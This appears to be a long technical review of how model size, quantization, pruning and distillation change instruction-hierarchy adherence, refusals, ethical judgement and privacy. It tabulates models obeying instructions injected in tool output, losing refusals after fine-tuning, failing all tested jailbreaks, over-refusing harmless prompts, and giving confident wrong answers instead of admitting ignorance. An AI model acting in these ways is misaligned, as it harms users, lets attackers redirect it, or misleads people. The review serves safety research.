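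Geng and colleagues found the opposite order. On average, GPT-4o mini followed the system's rule in 45.8% of conflicts and GPT-4o in 40.8%. Dividing these rates by each model's score for following a single rule gives about 54% for GPT-4o mini and 46% for GPT-4o.

The wording of the prompts explains part of the disagreement. In the shorter prompts, when the system message added that the model must always follow the system message's rule, GPT-4o followed it more often than the smaller model (63.8% against 49.4%). When both messages repeated the writing task, GPT-4o followed it less often (31.3% against 54.2%). Depending on the layout, a developer who tried only one could conclude that the smaller model had lost the ranking of instructions or that it followed the ranking better than GPT-4o.

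The ratio also depends heavily on the test. Llama models with 70 billion parameters have a ratio of about 15% in *IHEval*, 19% in *Control Illusion* and 51% in Moon and colleagues' study, so only comparisons within one test can show the effect of size.

### Size trends in five families

Moon and colleagues tested conflicts between system and user instructions, system and tool instructions, and user and tool instructions. The models had to keep to an output format, translate a passage instead of answering a question about it, protect an access code, or keep an assigned persona. The table shows each model's conflict ratio, averaged over the six languages used for the higher-ranked instruction.

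| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano: 82% | Mini: 88% | GPT-5: 97% |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 50% | 8B: 51% | 70B: 51% |
| Mistral | 8B: 31% | 14B: 32% | 24B: 35% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 63% | – | Sonnet: 61% |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 36% | – | 30B: 21% |

Only the GPT-5 family improved sharply with size. The ratio was nearly flat in Llama, although the largest model has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. When both instructions were in English and the system outranked the user, Llama's score without a conflict rose from 81% in the 3B model to 95% in the 70B model, but its score under conflict was almost the same in both (31% and 32%).

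Even the flat Llama trend depends on how the scores are averaged. If they are averaged over the four kinds of task before dividing, as in the paper's detailed tables, the Llama ratios come to about 63%, 56% and 51%, and the smallest model does best. This may be because a weak model also follows the lower-ranked instruction less reliably, and so has less to suppress, rather than because it ranks instructions better. Moon and colleagues found a similar effect with languages. English instructions were especially effective when they ranked higher, but were also among the hardest to override when they ranked lower.

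The fall in Qwen is also weaker evidence about capacity than it seems. The 30-billion-parameter model can store more than the 4-billion-parameter model, but it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it does slightly less computation per token.

### Newer models and text from tools

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including several small and large versions from the same family. Its 2,323 conflict scenarios cover both user messages that contradict the system message and tool output that contains unauthorised instructions. Some of the tool scenarios run in a simulated workplace, where the model chooses which tools to call. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which the higher-ranked requirement prevailed, averaged over five runs. The GPT-5 models used medium reasoning effort.

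| Model | System over user | User over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6 | 92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, no reasoning | 84.4 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 92.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B, reasoning | 91.2 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 71.6 | 16.7 |
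| Qwen3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |

All of these models passed at least 93% of the control scenarios, which contain no conflict, so dividing by the control scores would raise the figures by about 5 points at most. The low scores therefore don't come from a general inability to do the tasks, although the controls may be too easy to reveal smaller differences in skill.

The effect of size again differs between model families. GPT-5 Nano was 7 points behind Mini when the user contradicted the system, but 33 points behind when the instruction came from a tool. Claude Haiku was slightly better than the larger Sonnet at resisting instructions from tools, and the larger Qwen model was worse than the smaller one on both tests.

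In the GPT-5 and Gemma pairs, the smaller model fell furthest behind the larger one in resisting harmless instructions about format. GPT-5 Nano resisted instructions in tool text to change the language or layout of its answer 25% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5 Mini. Their rates were much closer for instructions to disclose information, at 70% and 85%. Without reasoning, the smaller Gemma model scored 19% on format and the larger one 49%, while on disclosure they scored 88% and 100%.

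Models may resist the more dangerous instructions partly because safety training has taught them to refuse such actions whoever asks. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly requests that are harmless in isolation, but say they can't rule out this effect. If safety training does help, tests that use harmful instructions could make a small model look better at ranking instructions than it is.

Reasoning before answering raised the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on tool text by 26 points, to above that of the 31-billion-parameter model without reasoning. The smaller model's weights were the same with and without reasoning, so it already had much of the ability it needed but didn't use it when it answered directly.

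Explicit warnings also helped some models. The same Gemma model with reasoning resisted 95.9% of instructions in tool output when given a detailed warning about them, compared with 72.8% without any warning. GPT-5 Nano improved only from 48.7% to 59.6%. In *IHEval*, stating the order of priority at the start of the system message raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on conflicting instructions only from 14.0% to 17.1%.

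### What size trends can say about compression

None of these four studies tested the same model before and after quantization, pruning or distillation. The Gemma 4 models in *IH-Benchmark* were 4-bit copies, but McCauley and colleagues did not run the originals, so their results don't show how much ability the copies lost through quantization. The 31-billion-parameter copy with reasoning scored above 90% on both kinds of conflict, which shows that a 4-bit model can rank instructions well.

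The size trends count against a simple rule that models with fewer weights rank instructions worse. As size increased, Llama's performance stayed level and Qwen's got worse, and the smaller Claude Haiku kept up with Sonnet on some tests. These trends don't rule out an effect of capacity, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training. They also aren't a basis for predicting the damage from compression, because rounding or pruning disturbs a model that learned to use more capacity, while a model trained small learned to work within its limits.

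Heavy compression is likely to lower scores when instructions conflict, because it damages plain instruction following, as von Rad and colleagues found in pruned models. Lower scores alone would not mean that a compressed model had lost the ranking, since its conflict ratio could stay the same.

How far compression could weaken the ranking depends on how often the original model follows it. GPT-5, with a ratio of 97%, could drop a long way. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Control Illusion* followed the system's rule in only about 10% of conflicts, so it could drop only slightly. In a model that follows the rule about half the time, churn could be high even if the average barely moved.

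A test of compressed copies would also have to separate obedience from failure. In Moon and colleagues' access-code task, a model passes if it doesn't grant access, reveal the code or repeat much of the system message. Gibberish would pass, so a badly damaged copy could appear to guard the code well. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by counting separately the replies that follow only the system's rule, only the user's, or neither. They then calculate

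priority adherence = system's rule only / (system's rule only + user's rule only)

Suppose a model follows the system's rule in 60% of conflicts, the user's in 30% and neither in 10%. The shares are 40%, 20% and 40% for copy A, and 40%, 50% and 10% for copy B. Both copies follow the system's rule a third less often than the original. But priority adherence, the share of cases won by the system's rule when the model follows one of the two, stays at 67% in copy A and falls to 44% in copy B, so only copy B has become worse at ranking instructions.

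## What distilled models and models trained small keep and lose

Using fewer weights and rounding the weights both save memory, but they may not harm the same behaviours. Rounding disturbs behaviour that a model has already learned, whereas a model that was small from the start may never have learned it. It may have lacked the capacity, or nobody may have trained it to behave that way, and a low test score isn't enough to tell which.

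A distilled model can also miss a behaviour because the training prompts never elicited it from the teacher. Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and the student 50% of the time. The distillation loss for that choice is about 0.6. If 1% of the training prompts are harmful, this disagreement adds about 0.006 to the average loss. If none are, it adds nothing, so a student could match its teacher perfectly on the training set and still comply with every harmful request.

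The effect of distillation also depends on the student's starting point. Some students are small chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and distillation can erase those refusals. Others are base models with no safety training, so any refusals have to come from the teacher.

### Fewer weights and coarser weights in one family

Lin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, along with 4-bit copies, so the effect of having fewer weights can be compared directly with the effect of storing them less precisely. In the table, higher scores are better and the memory figures are approximate.

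| Qwen2.5 model | Memory for weights | Ethics | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16 bits | 14 GB | 83.8 | 67.1 | 41.5 | 28.3 |
| 7B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 3.5 GB | 83.9 | 68.1 | 40.2 | 29.2 |
| 7B, 4 bits (AWQ) | 3.5 GB | 83.8 | 67.7 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| 3B, 16 bits | 6 GB | 80.1 | 68.8 | 40.5 | 30.0 |
| 1.5B, 16 bits | 3 GB | 77.5 | 69.4 | 40.9 | 71.8 |
| 0.5B, 16 bits | 1 GB | 65.7 | 62.4 | 27.6 | 49.0 |

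The ethics score falls at every step down in size, but it does not fall when the 7-billion-parameter model is compressed to 4 bits. The 4-bit copies take about as much memory as the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and score 6 points higher. For this kind of judgement, having fewer weights lowers the score more than storing them less precisely. Jin and colleagues suggest that each independent fact needs its own share of the weights, which would explain this result if knowledge of moral norms works the same way. Differences in training between the sizes could also contribute.

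As the models get smaller, the ethics score falls first, while robustness and privacy hold steady down to 1.5 billion parameters and then drop. The smallest model has 66% of the largest one's privacy score, 78% of its ethics score and 93% of its robustness score. Ethics is therefore lost first if "first" means the earliest decline, and privacy if it means the lowest retention at the smallest size.

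The fairness scores do not follow this pattern, jumping from 30 to 72 as model size drops from 3 to 1.5 billion parameters and then falling to 49. Fairness also rose from 36 to 72 in the badly damaged copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Lin and colleagues pruned in the 2:4 pattern. Part of the score comes from questions that ask for a preference between groups, so a model may gain points by failing to answer as instructed, as von Rad and colleagues suspected of their own pruned Llama.

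These jumps distort the overall score, which averages the four columns. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ranks as the most trustworthy of the four sizes on that score, at 64.9 against 55.2 for the largest. Without the fairness column, the averages from largest to smallest are 64.1, 63.1, 62.6 and 51.9, a slow decline followed by a sharp drop.

Lin and colleagues recommend rounding a larger model's weights instead of using a model trained small. They compared 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B with four models of 360 to 500 million parameters and concluded that the rounded copies were better on every dimension. On ethics, the 4-bit copies did score higher, at 74 and 79 against 51 to 66 for the small models. On privacy, however, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored 48.6 and the copies about 40. The copies' advantage in fairness depends on the choice of the 1.5-billion-parameter model,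 since a 4-bit copy of the 3-billion-parameter version would have scored about 30 to 32, below all four small models.

They also distilled one student by training Qwen2.5 3B to imitate the 7B model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Its ethics score rose from 80.1 to 82.1, closing a little over half the gap with its teacher, and its other scores rose by 1 to 2.5 points. They did not train a comparison student on the same instructions without a teacher, so the gains may come from the extra training. The student scored higher than its teacher in robustness and fairness, which imitation alone would not explain.

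### Refusals and the number of weights

Lin and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so their results can't show whether refusals decline in smaller models as ethics does. Other evidence suggests refusals depend more on how developers train a model than on how large it is. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the results for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on OR-Bench, one of their tests.

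| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |

Among models of nearly the same size, the share of unsafe replies ranged from almost none to about 30%. Across all 21 models, this share was almost uncorrelated with how often a model refused harmless prompts (correlation −0.03). For example, Airavata, a Hindi model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts but still answered many harmful ones.

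Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family, across generations and sizes, and differs more between families. The pattern is plausible, but they had too few models per family for the differences to be statistically significant. Their two automated judges agreed closely about over-refusals but often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on politically sensitive prompts and similarly found that the number of parameters had no effect on how often they refused. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused more often than any other model, including the larger ones, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo complied most often.

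Eight billion parameters are evidently enough for a model to refuse often, but half a billion may not be enough for it to refuse the right requests. In *Silent Alarm*, Qwen3 1.7B gave harmful replies about four times as often as Qwen3 4B, and the smaller model's internal activity separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones less clearly. Very small models may therefore have trouble recognising harm even if they have learned to refuse.

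### Students that already refused harmful requests

Distillation can weaken refusals without making the student any smaller. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, the researchers paired three small chat models with larger teachers from their own families. The students were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, and the teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The loss gave equal weight to the written answer and to the teacher's probabilities:

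L = 0.5 × (loss on the written answer) + 0.5 × (distance from the teacher)

The researchers trained one version of each student on text with the chat markers and another on the same text without them. They also trained students on the written answers alone, without a teacher. They tested all the students in the chat format. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first on SORRY-Bench and then on HarmBench.

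| | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 / 12.2 | 16.0 / 11.6 | 36.3 / 17.7 |
| Distilled, plain text | 27.4 / 29.8 | 19.2 / 14.3 | 34.9 / 17.8 |
| Distilled, chat format | 30.9 / 39.8 | 51.4 / 19.6 | 41.0 / 30.8 |
| No teacher, chat format | 28.7 / 22.5 | 53.2 / 13.3 | 41.7 / 31.9 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests. A lack of capacity can't be the reason, because each student was the same size before distillation and refused more often. In Qwen, and in Gemma on SORRY-Bench, most of the damage doesn't seem to come from the teacher, since training on the written answers alone reduced safety about as much. Only Llama became much less safe with a teacher than without one, by 17 points on HarmBench.

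The format may matter because training on thousands of harmless replies after the marker that opens the assistant's turn could weaken the marker's link with refusal. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. After training in the chat format, the students' refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the originals, compared with at least 0.97 after training on plain text. In Gemma, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction shrank by half. But changes in the refusal direction can't explain everything, because Llama's hardly changed after distillation on plain text and its failure rate on HarmBench still more than doubled.

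The researchers then gave the student and teacher different formats. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but the largest losses appeared only when both used the chat format. Llama also lost heavily on HarmBench when both used plain text, but hardly at all when the formats differed. Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The 18.3% is surprising because training in the chat format without a teacher had raised the rate to 53.2%. Giving the teacher plain text seems to have prevented the damage, perhaps because the student learned less from the training overall.

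Gemma's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat format but only to 23.6 with plain text. When half the examples used the chat format, the score reached 29.6, but the failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 38.9%.

### Students of a reasoning model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six smaller models distilled from it, called students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the students with chat models of the same size and family. Each cell in the table gives the chat model's figure first, then the student's.

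| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing a toxic text | 11.9 → 23.3 | 32.6 → 15.7 | 27.4 → 22.4 | 8.1 → 19.7 | 20.0 → 20.3 |
| Stereotyped replies (%) | 16 → 39 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 4.5 → 10.5 |
| Declining questions about events after training (%) | 29.1 → 13.5 | 16.5 → 12.2 | 24.3 → 0.4 | 37.0 → 6.5 | 26.7 → 8.2 |
| Declining to judge everyday conduct (%) | 0 → 49.8 | 0 → 15.7 | 1.5 → 21.4 | 1.1 → 41.1 | 0.7 → 32.0 |
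| Correct, when it did judge (%) | 68.0 → 66.7 | 70.3 → 58.2 | 48.8 → 57.5 | 26.4 → 27.5 | 53.4 → 52.5 |

Average toxicity hardly changed, because two students were more toxic than their chat counterparts and two were less toxic. Nearly all of the rise in average stereotyping came from the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

The most consistent change was that all four students admitted ignorance less often than the chat models. The questions came from the last five months of 2025, after every model in the comparison had finished training, so the honest reply was usually that the model didn't know. The 14-billion-parameter student declined only one of about 230 questions, while its chat counterpart declined 56. The student gave a few more right answers, but the share of wrong answers rose from about 56% to 77%.

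The students also refused more often to give moral verdicts, even on harmless scenarios. Kini and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the scenarios that a model judged, which hides the effect of these refusals. The average share of all scenarios judged correctly fell from 53% to 36%, although accuracy on the verdicts given fell by less than a percentage point. A user would find the students less helpful as moral advisers, but the results don't show that they lost moral knowledge. The test is also questionable, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model was right only 26% of the time when choosing between two verdicts, far below what guessing would give.

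Privacy appeared to improve. Each prompt contained personal details of five people, such as email addresses, and asked the model to repeat one. The students disclosed it in 81% of cases, compared with 86% for the chat models. After three examples of disclosure, the rates were 50% for the students and 97% for the chat models. But a model can also disclose less because it fails to find the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning disclosed the details in 77% of cases and refused in fewer than 1%, so in over a fifth it did neither.

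On a set of harmful requests called HADES, Kini and colleagues report a safety score of 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled ones. Most of the distilled models never had refusals to lose. According to DeepSeek's model card, five of the six started from base models, two of them specialised in mathematics, and only the 70-billion-parameter one started from a chat model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts, but documents no such training for the distilled models, which learned from about 800,000 of R1's outputs.

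R1 was also a poor teacher of refusal. In a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, attacks on R1 succeeded for all 50 harmful prompts. A safer teacher might have helped, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that larger or safer teachers don't reliably produce safer students. They also found that students' unsafe replies resemble those of the models they started from.

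However, a small model can learn to refuse largely through distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that Qwen3 8B was distilled from a 235-billion-parameter teacher and did not go through the teacher's reinforcement learning. In *Silent Alarm*, Qwen3 8B gave harmful replies to only 6.7% of dangerous prompts. The gap between it and the R1 students is better evidence about their training than about what a small model can learn.

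### Refusal and judgement in the same students

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six R1 students with risky questions that they should refuse, and with multiple-choice questions about whether a text was harmful, which require finer judgement. The table shows how often the chat models and then the students refused, and how well they recognised discrimination.

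| Student | Risky questions refused (%) | Discrimination questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 → 59.0 | 50.7 → 38.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2 → 60.5 | 61.5 → 36.1 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 → 59.4 | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 → 59.4 | 83.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 → 62.9 | 73.5 → 57.0 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 → 55.1 | 76.5 → 62.2 |

In all six pairs, refusal rates differ by less than 5 points, but the student is worse at recognising discrimination. This seems to support the view that fine judgement is lost before refusal, and it fits von Rad and colleagues' finding that only their distilled models lost more on ambiguous dilemmas than on clear ones. But not every kind of judgement declined, since the Llama 8B student was much better than the chat model at recognising infringements of people's rights (85% against 51%).

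Zhang and colleagues say the distilled models were trained from the chat models, but according to DeepSeek's model card this is true only of the largest. The 70-billion-parameter pair is therefore the only one that compares the same model before and after distillation. After distillation, its refusals rose slightly and its recognition of discrimination fell by 14 points. The model stayed the same size, so this shows that distillation can change the two behaviours separately, but not that reduced capacity does.

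The small change in refusals also seems to conflict with the collapse that Kini and colleagues found. The tests were in different languages, and the chat models in the Chinese test refused only 52% to 64% of the risky questions to begin with. Whether distilled students appear to have lost their refusals may depend partly on the test.

### Two older findings about size

In an early paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models did worse on general tests after training to be helpful and harmless, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did not. Researchers call this drop in performance an alignment tax.

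Later results suggest that the tax depends heavily on the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 points on average, and they found no significant decline in reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang found that even a large student, with 14 billion parameters, lost about half its general ability when it learned safety reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

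Moral self-correction is the ability to give less biased or harmful answers when asked to. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that it appeared at about 22 billion parameters. If that were a fixed threshold, models small enough to run on a phone would lack it.

Kini and colleagues' toxicity test is a rough check, because they ran it with both a neutral instruction and one that forbade toxic content. The table shows how much the instruction forbidding toxic content reduced toxicity compared with the neutral one. The s1.1 models learned how to reason by training on written examples.

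| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat models | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Students of R1 | 23% | 32% | 40% |
| s1.1 models | −2% | 1% | 8% |

Avoiding toxic language is easier than correcting for social bias, so the test doesn't refute the original finding. But all three series respond more strongly as they get larger, and two of them respond well below 22 billion parameters. Training also makes a large difference at a given size. The smallest student of R1 reduced its toxicity by a larger fraction than an s1.1 model with nine times as many parameters did.

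## Whether training can decide what is lost first

What a model loses under compression may depend partly on what its training and the compression method reward it for keeping. If so, a developer could change the order in which the model loses behaviours by changing those rewards. A simple model of limited capacity shows how this might work.

### Dividing limited room between behaviours

Suppose a network has to store more than m independent quantities, called features, in m numbers and then recover them. A feature might be whether a request is harmful, or whether two instructions conflict. Feature i has variance σᵢ², and the training loss multiplies the squared error in recovering it by a weight wᵢ. Storage and recovery are both linear, so the network can only add features together in fixed proportions.

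Multiplying each feature by √wᵢ makes all errors count equally. The best linear scheme is then a projection onto m directions, the standard result behind principal component analysis. If cᵢ is the share of one dimension that feature i receives, the loss is

L = Σ wᵢσᵢ² (1 − cᵢ), with each cᵢ between 0 and 1 and Σ cᵢ = m

Giving feature i more room lowers the loss at a constant rate, wᵢσᵢ². The loss is therefore lowest when the m features with the largest wᵢσᵢ² each get a whole dimension and the rest get nothing.

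The table applies this to five behaviours, using invented numbers and treating each behaviour as a single feature. Refusals and the instruction hierarchy have low variances because harmful requests and conflicting instructions are rare.

| Behaviour | Loss weight | Variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Refusals | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ethical judgement | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Calibration | 1 | 3 | 3 |
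| Instruction hierarchy | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

As the network's room shrinks from five dimensions to none, it loses the instruction hierarchy first, then calibration, ethical judgement, refusals and truthfulness. With room for three, it therefore keeps truthfulness, refusals and ethical judgement. If the developer triples the weight on the hierarchy to 12, the hierarchy's product rises to 6, and the network with room for three keeps the hierarchy and drops ethical judgement, although nothing about ethical judgement has changed. At any weight below 8, the hierarchy's product stays below 4 and the network keeps the original three behaviours.

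### Rare features can share room

A network that isn't purely linear can store more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks whose one nonlinear step sets negative outputs to zero. When features were often active, a network with two dimensions represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Paired features interfere only when both are active, which happens 4% of the time if they are independent (0.2 × 0.2).

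Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how much room each feature should get. They measured the capacity of feature i, whose stored direction is Wᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions along the same dimension have a capacity of 1/2 each. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions would gain equally from slightly more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension only if, at a capacity of 1, its gain from slightly more would still be larger than theirs.

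For a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, they derived an exact rule:

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), limited to the range 0 to 1

Here vᵢ is the feature's importance, λ is a threshold set so that the capacities add up to the total available, and k measures how concentrated a feature's activity is in rare, large values. If k is 3 or less, the network keeps each feature whole or drops it, as in the linear case. A feature that is active a tenth of the time, and normally distributed when active, has a k of 30. At that k, the network drops a feature only if its importance is below about 7% of λ.

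If we use the five products as the importances in this formula, with k = 30 and room for three, the allocation is quite different. Each cell shows the room allocated before and after the developer triples the weight on the hierarchy.

| Behaviour | Linear model | With rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Refusals | 1 → 1 | 0.75 → 0.56 |
| Ethical judgement | 1 → 0 | 0.58 → 0.44 |
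| Calibration | 0 → 0 | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Instruction hierarchy | 0 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.69 |

When behaviours share capacity, the extra capacity for the hierarchy comes from three behaviours instead of one. None of the three is lost completely, but each is subject to more interference, which a developer who checked only for complete loss would miss.

The training loss may not determine the order in which features are lost. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), every feature is equally important, and a network that is too narrow still drops some of them. If the features are also equally common, nothing in the loss favours one over another, so two training runs could drop different ones.

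These are toy models, and real behaviours overlap, since refusing and judging conduct both require recognising harm. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), finds that measured loss in language models falls with width as superposition theory predicts, but that the mechanism behind this fit is still unknown. The allocation argument also assumes that the network is trained at its limited capacity. Ordinary rounding happens after training and doesn't reallocate capacity. To change what survives, a developer has to change the compression objective, prepare the model before compression, or train the smaller model directly.

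### Changing what quantization preserves

Besides keeping a compressed copy's outputs close to the original's, as quantization methods usually do, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tried to keep them away from the base model's. Their loss is

L = KL(chat model, compressed copy) − α · KL(base model, compressed copy)

where KL is the distance between two lists of token probabilities used in distillation. The distance to the chat model covers the 500 tokens that it considers most likely. The distance to the base model covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. If the base model gives a token 30% and the chat model gives it 5%, that token probably belongs in the second set. A token with 40% in both models doesn't, because alignment training didn't change it.

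The method leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the rotations and scales that OSTQuant, an existing method, applies before rounding. Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is much harsher than rounding weights alone. They used 128 passages from Wikipedia and no safety data. For Llama 2 7B, the method took about 26 minutes on one processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

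Ordinary compression lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, from 62.6% to 57.5%, and its MMLU knowledge score from 68.3% to 62.8%, so the model retained about 92% of each original score. With the new loss, it retained 96% of its SafetyBench score (60.1%) and still about 92% of its MMLU score. This is direct evidence that the compression objective can affect which of two abilities declines more.

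The gain was smaller in the other models. Llama 2 7B rose from 48.9% to 49.7% and Qwen2 7B from 66.5% to 66.8%. The size of the Llama 3.1 gain is also uncertain, because Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen α using the same test. The score was between 58.1% and 58.7% at three lower values of α, 60.1% at the chosen value of 0.75, and 59.0% at 1.

SafetyBench has seven categories, including ethics, so its results show whether the average hides losses in individual categories. The table gives the change from OSTQuant in percentage points.

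| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +1.2 | +7.5 |
| Unfairness and bias | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| Physical health | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| Mental health | +3.2 | +2.3 |
| Illegal activities | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| Ethics and morality | +2.9 | −3.8 |
| Privacy and property | +8.4 | +0.1 |

Every category improved in Llama 3.1. In Llama 2, the rise in the average came entirely from offensiveness, where the compressed copy scored 10 points above the uncompressed chat model. The average of the other six categories fell slightly, and ethics fell most. Each category has roughly 1,600 of the 11,435 questions, so a change of about 3.4 points could be noise, and the fall in ethics is only just larger than that. Still, one would expect this pattern if a method that protects safety in general favoured one part of it over another.

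### Using quantization to restore refusals

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used quantization to restore refusals in chat models that had lost them through further training on data containing harmful examples. Before that training, a simple linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless requests by the activations in each layer. The further training brought the activations for the two kinds of request closer together.

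Q-realign adjusts the scales and clipping limits used in rounding, with a different objective for each kind of request. For harmless requests, it keeps each layer's output close to what it was. For harmful ones, it minimises

log(1 + exp(−z))

where z is the classifier's score, and a higher score means the activations look more like those of a harmful request in the aligned model. A score of 2 costs 0.13 and a score of −2 costs 2.13, so the method has a strong incentive to move activations that are on the wrong side.

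The table shows results at 8 bits, after further training on data with 10% harmful examples. Harmful replies were measured on AdvBench, and ability as accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Harmful replies (%) | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2 → 8.7 | 48.3 → 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 → 4.0 | 68.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 → 5.8 | 74.3 → 72.8 |

Refusals rose sharply while ability, measured by MMLU, fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points, so quantization doesn't have to weaken refusals before ability. The process took 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

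Tan and colleagues also varied the mix of the 200 calibration requests, which is close to changing a loss weight. Cutting the share of harmful requests from 75% to 50% raised harmful replies in Llama 2 from 8.7% to 15.8%, with almost no change in ability. But when all the requests were harmful, nothing in the objective preserved ordinary behaviour, and the model's output became incoherent. The output also became incoherent when they rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. Harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4%, barely above guessing. Tan and colleagues don't count either result as an improvement in safety.

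### Training at the precision that users run

Quantization-aware training and further training after rounding both let the weights adapt to the lower precision, but how they adapt depends on the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested three such methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, giving each only ten examples. The examples were ordinary conversations in one version, harmless instructions paired with replies that encouraged the model to comply with anything in another, and harmful requests with harmful answers in a third. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at 4 bits; for the original model, it was 0.3%.

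| Method | Ordinary examples | Examples that encourage compliance | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

Even ordinary examples weakened refusals, so training at the final precision isn't enough to protect a behaviour the examples don't contain. The examples also mattered far more than the precision. With ordinary examples, AQLM's figure was 17.1% at 8 bits and 18.5% at 4 bits. General conversation ability hardly changed, with MT-Bench scores of 6.4 to 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.65 for the original.

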